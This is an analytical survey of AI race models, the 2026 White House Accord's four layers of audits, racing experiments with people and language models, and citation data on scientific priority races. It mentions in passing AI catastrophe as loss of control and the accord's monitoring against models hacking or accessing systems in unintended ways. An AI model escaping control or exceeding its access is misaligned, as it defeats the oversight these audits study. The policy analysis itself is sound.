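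The contest's large role also follows partly from how Gan sets its strength. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's chance of dominating the market. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put 50 percent of their computing power into research, then chooses the strength of the contest that makes them do so. At that share the value of a month is 8.3 percent, while discounting and the uncounted harm can explain only 0.75 percent, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5. Gan acknowledges this. The calculation shows that something strong must be pushing laboratories that behave this way, but it could be national rivalry or overconfidence about safety rather than the prize.

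The assumed research share also determines only the product of the contest's strength and the prize's share of the total stakes. If the strength stays the same and the prize is a quarter of the stakes instead of half, the laboratories put only 8 percent of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. Removing the contest first would still close 86 percent of the remaining gap.

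### Where the fit fails

For some inputs, such as a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes it an equilibrium for laboratories to put 50 percent of their computing power into research. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each month at a given capability is more dangerous and slowing down reduces the danger less. With a nine-month period, the extra exposure cancels 6.4 of the 11 percent that a month of safety research removes. A laboratory whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either by going as fast as possible or by almost stopping. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, the laboratories put 95 percent of their computing power into research, everything except the safety share.

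The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, the value of a month is only 0.63 percent. Discounting and the uncounted harm alone then push the laboratories beyond a 50 percent share, which leaves nothing to attribute to the contest.

These limits are close to actual forecasts. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 percent, and median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff period. Gan reasonably expects the danger to be higher in a full-speed takeoff, which the surveys don't assume. But if the danger is 10 percent, the model doesn't support blaming the prize for the race.

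In Gan's baseline, two laboratories would put 11 percent of their computing power into research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 percent, the model's limit, with an 81 percent chance. Each new laboratory brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed amount. The baseline also assumes that a new laboratory reduces the hazard each of the others adds, so the total hazard stays the same at a given research share. If every laboratory instead keeps its full hazard, adding laboratories can reduce the research each one does, but the overall risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

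### Restraint by one, and publication by all

Suppose one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would require. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of the one the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the cut in the laboratory's own contribution to the hazard, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent if the rivals had not reacted.

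When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals barely react in the baseline, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller relative to the other stakes. A firm's commitment to caution is therefore less reliable here than in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A promise by all three laboratories to follow the common rule would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can be an equilibrium because firms respond to each other's progress, but in Gan's model each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period.

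Full publication works much better. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and each would have an equal chance of the prize however hard it worked. Its research would also advance every laboratory's models, so the danger and the time saved would both depend on the group's average effort. Each laboratory would then face the same tradeoff as the group, and their average research share would fall to that of the common rule.

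Publishing everything immediately goes further than what companies usually mean by open source. A laboratory that releases a model six months after building it still has a six-month lead, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to race again. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan treats the danger as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation doesn't include misuse of the published work. No laboratory would choose to publish everything while its rivals kept their work secret, so this would need enforcement, as the common rule would.

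### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
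- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but it creates no legal duty now. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no single method of testing. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his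 ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord also does not address speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains just as much from being early. Writing the four layers into law would make them compulsory but would not change this incentive.

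The accord could still make development safer. If audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories would also raise their research share to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and without that increase the chance would fall further. If audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same speed, but they would speed up and bring it back to 66 percent. Here, risk compensation cancels only part of the improvement.

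The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so the audits may do little to prevent the secret racing that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

Gan's conclusion leaves out one way the accord might slow a company down. The companies promised to fix the problems their auditors find, and some fixes could take months. If a board committee held back a model until the fixes were finished, the audit would in effect limit the company's speed. However, the accord's text does not explicitly give the committee or the auditor the power to stop training or deployment.

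## What experiments and field data show about racers

Models of technology races make assumptions about how racers behave and what losers receive. Researchers have used online games to study that behaviour, and publication records to measure what scientists lose by coming second.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online volunteers to play rival technology companies. They recruited 471 people, and 340 finished.

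The game is the earlier example of private risk, with safe steps of 1 and unsafe steps of 1.5. Both players choose at the same time in each round. If both choose safe steps, each earns 1 point, and if both choose unsafe steps, each earns 2. If only one chooses an unsafe step, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

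The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Tied players each face their own risk, but a loser can't have a setback.

If players had to choose one kind of step for the whole race, their expected earnings would be:

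| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With only these two strategies, "both unsafe" is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 51.5 percent, and "both safe" is the only one when it is above about 92.1 percent. In between, both are equilibria. The 60 and 90 percent groups are both in this range, so the benchmark doesn't predict that they will behave differently.

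Real players can change their minds, which makes unconditional caution a poor strategy. A player facing an opponent who is always safe can take one unsafe step at the start and win by half a step. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, that one step carries a 10 percent risk and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the opponent's previous step, one with a safe first step and one with an unsafe first step. With these added, "always safe" is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10 and 60 percent risk, the equilibrium strategies start with an unsafe step. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other.

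### How people played

From the second round on, 56.4 percent of choices were unsafe in the group facing a maximum risk of 90 percent, compared with 55.8 percent in the group facing a maximum of 60 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 percent group would be safer.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players were unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The difference between the groups is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant in an analysis that accounts for players' backgrounds and the links between partners. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a higher private risk makes people more careful.

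Players' willingness to take risks, as measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous step. If the opponent had just been unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The effect was much weaker and just missed statistical significance in the analysis planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

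The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This effect is barely statistically significant and comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data. After making an unsafe choice, players who are ahead are instead slightly more likely to make another.

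The rules also make the game a poor test of the frustrated laggard, who gambles because losing is almost as bad as a disaster. A player who is sure to lose should always be unsafe, because unsafe play earns more each round and the loser cannot cause a setback. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the loser can even expect to earn more points than the winner. For example, if one player gains half a step in the first round of a nine-round race and both are unsafe from then on, the leader expects 12 points and the follower 17.

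The risk in the experiment is private, so the experiment does not test a shared disaster. If a setback wiped out both players' earnings, a player could no longer protect itself by staying behind, and each would have reason to worry about the other's carelessness. An experiment with shared losses could also test Tan's argument that a larger shared loss does not delay deployment. Fernández Domingos and Han list the private risk among their study's limitations, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a shared one.

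### Copying what works

Few people work out an equilibrium before they act. Evolutionary game theory instead assumes that people copy strategies that have done well. Han, Pereira and colleagues applied this idea to AI in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019). That paper contains an early version of a model they published in a journal in 2020, and the experiment uses a variant of that model.

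The model has a population of 100 players who race each other, each with a fixed strategy. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another player's and may switch to the other's strategy. In the experiment's version, if strategy *A* earns *f*_A and strategy *B* earns *f*_B, a player using *B* switches to *A* with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*f*_A − *f*_B))).

A higher *β* makes players more likely to copy successful strategies. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The model predicts how common each strategy will be in the long run.

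A safe player needs *W* rounds to win the race, and an unsafe player moves *s* times as fast. All players earn a small payoff in each round, and the winner gets a large prize *B*. A player who is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*.

When victory is near, *W* is small and the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. The model counts payoffs per round, so two safe players get about *B*/(2*W*) each, and two unsafe players get (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). Both would therefore be better off safe if

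*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* per round, and leaves the safe player with almost nothing. If a player is equally likely to meet either kind, being safe pays better only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are risks of 33 and 78 percent. Between these levels, imitation spreads unsafe behaviour even though everyone would do better if all were safe. At a risk of 75 percent, unsafe players make up 81 percent of the population in the long run, and at 90 percent they almost disappear. The upper threshold rises with the number of racers because a single unsafe player can beat all the safe ones.

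When victory is distant, the small earnings in each round matter more than the prize. A player who starts safe and then copies its opponent is at a disadvantage against an unsafe player for only one round, which hardly matters in a long race. Safe behaviour can then survive without outside enforcement, even if unsafe players are rarely caught. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards and penalties are most needed when victory is near. They add that announcing that powerful AI will arrive soon could make developers less careful.

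They also warn against regulating unsafe development when the risk is below the lower threshold, because the racers would then be better off taking the risk. Their warning does not account for harm to people outside the race.

Imitation reasonably describes how companies behave when they release product after product and can see which approaches succeed. It describes a one-time race less well, because nobody can copy the winner in time.

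The experiment gives the evolutionary model only limited support. With strong imitation, the model predicts that 99, 98 and 2 percent of choices will be unsafe at the three risk levels, according to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The actual figures were 64, 56 and 56 percent. To fit them, Fernández Domingos and Han set *β* to 0.01, which makes the players' choices close to random, since a player copies a strategy worth 10 points more only 52 percent of the time.

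### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, put seven language models into the same two-player game and compared them with the people in the experiment. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The other three models, all Gemini Flash, ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

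GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it made its choices differently. The opponent's previous step was the best predictor of people's choices but did little to predict the model's. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more strongly than people did, choosing unsafely in almost every decision at the lowest risk level and in almost none at the highest. GPT-5-nano barely responded to the risk level.

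Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. Human players showed all eleven of the common patterns that the researchers used to sort the first five rounds of play. Every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano players followed one of three.

Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious of six versions to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. A simulated race could therefore produce almost any level of risk-taking, depending on how the experimenter described the players.

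Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups:

| Players | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the group grew. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these races can't isolate the effect of competition.

With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. With a risk-seeking executive, it took them 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. The order probably reversed because unsafe steps are faster, so players who take more of them end up in front. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how falling behind affects people.

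It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test and may have done better. Even so, language models are poor stand-ins for people in this game, because neither their average behaviour nor their range of behaviour reliably matches that of people. The results are more informative about the models themselves, at least under the prompts the researchers used.

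### What scientists lose by coming second

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested the winner-takes-all assumption in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps the data confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which rival teams had uploaded results for the same or a very similar protein before any of them knew of the others' results.

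The team whose data came out second was only slightly less likely to publish its work, but 20 percent less likely to get it into a leading journal. Its work received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, so the winner got 56 percent of the pair's citations and the loser 44 percent. Most of this gap comes from the journals the papers appeared in, because citations to papers in the same journal differ by only about 4 percent.

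Winning was not completely random. Based on their past records, the winning teams could expect about 6 percent more citations anyway, but controlling for such differences hardly changed the results.

Losers whose work came out within about a month of the winner's received as many citations as the winner, while those about eight months behind received half as many. Citations also depended on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one received 65 percent of their combined citations, but a lesser-known winner received only 46 percent, less than the well-known laboratory it had beaten.

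Losing also affected careers. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations for their other work. The difference was 34 percent for newer scientists and 16 percent for experienced ones.

The race did not always end with the first discovery. Teams that were still working when a rival published took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already uploaded their results. They used the extra time to study more proteins or to explain what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. The figures leave out any teams that gave up before uploading their data.

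Scientists expect losing a race to be more likely and much more harmful than it is. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected the loser to get 41 citations for every 100 the winner got, but the measured figure is 79. Respondents also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, but it is about 3 percent overall and 8 percent for projects like the one in the survey.

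These beliefs matter because racers respond to the prize they expect. In the earlier two-firm patent race with running costs, each firm's effort falls from 0.36 to 0.26 if the loser gets 41 percent as much as the winner, and to 0.18 if the loser gets 79 percent. In this illustrative calculation, firms with the biologists' beliefs would work about 40 percent harder than the real rewards justified.

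The winner-takes-all assumption is clearly wrong for citations in this field. It may be right for a patent or a decisive weapon, and citations are weak evidence of how AI companies would divide a market.

### Whether contested work is worse

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied whether competition makes real work less careful, which the experiment and the citation data do not show. They used the same archive, which includes scores for how precisely each structure fits the experimental data. They predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, based on what scientists knew about the protein before starting work on it. They ranked the proteins by this prediction and compared those near the top with those near the bottom.

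The most promising proteins were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months faster, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Competition seems to be at least partly responsible for the lower quality of work on promising proteins. Hill and Stein tested whether these proteins are simply harder to solve by looking at publicly funded groups whose job is to map many different proteins, and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should drop just as much for these groups' most promising proteins, but it dropped less. In a survey experiment covering several fields, scientists who believed that a project was very competitive planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks.

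The more careless team does not seem more likely to win a race. In the races studied in *Scooped!*, the winners' and losers' structures were almost equal in quality. This fits the safety models in which evenly matched racers all reduce their care by the same amount, so none gains an advantage.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment at a cost of about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The study supports the assumption that racers give up care for speed, but others could correct the mistakes in this case. Scientists might be more careful if a mistake could not be undone.

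One remedy is to reward second place. The journal *PLoS Biology* has a policy of considering papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan tested the idea with an evolutionary model of science in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. In the model, rewards for being first led scientists to run smaller, less reliable studies, and larger rewards for second place reduced this effect. Faster journal decisions, however, could encourage lower-quality research.
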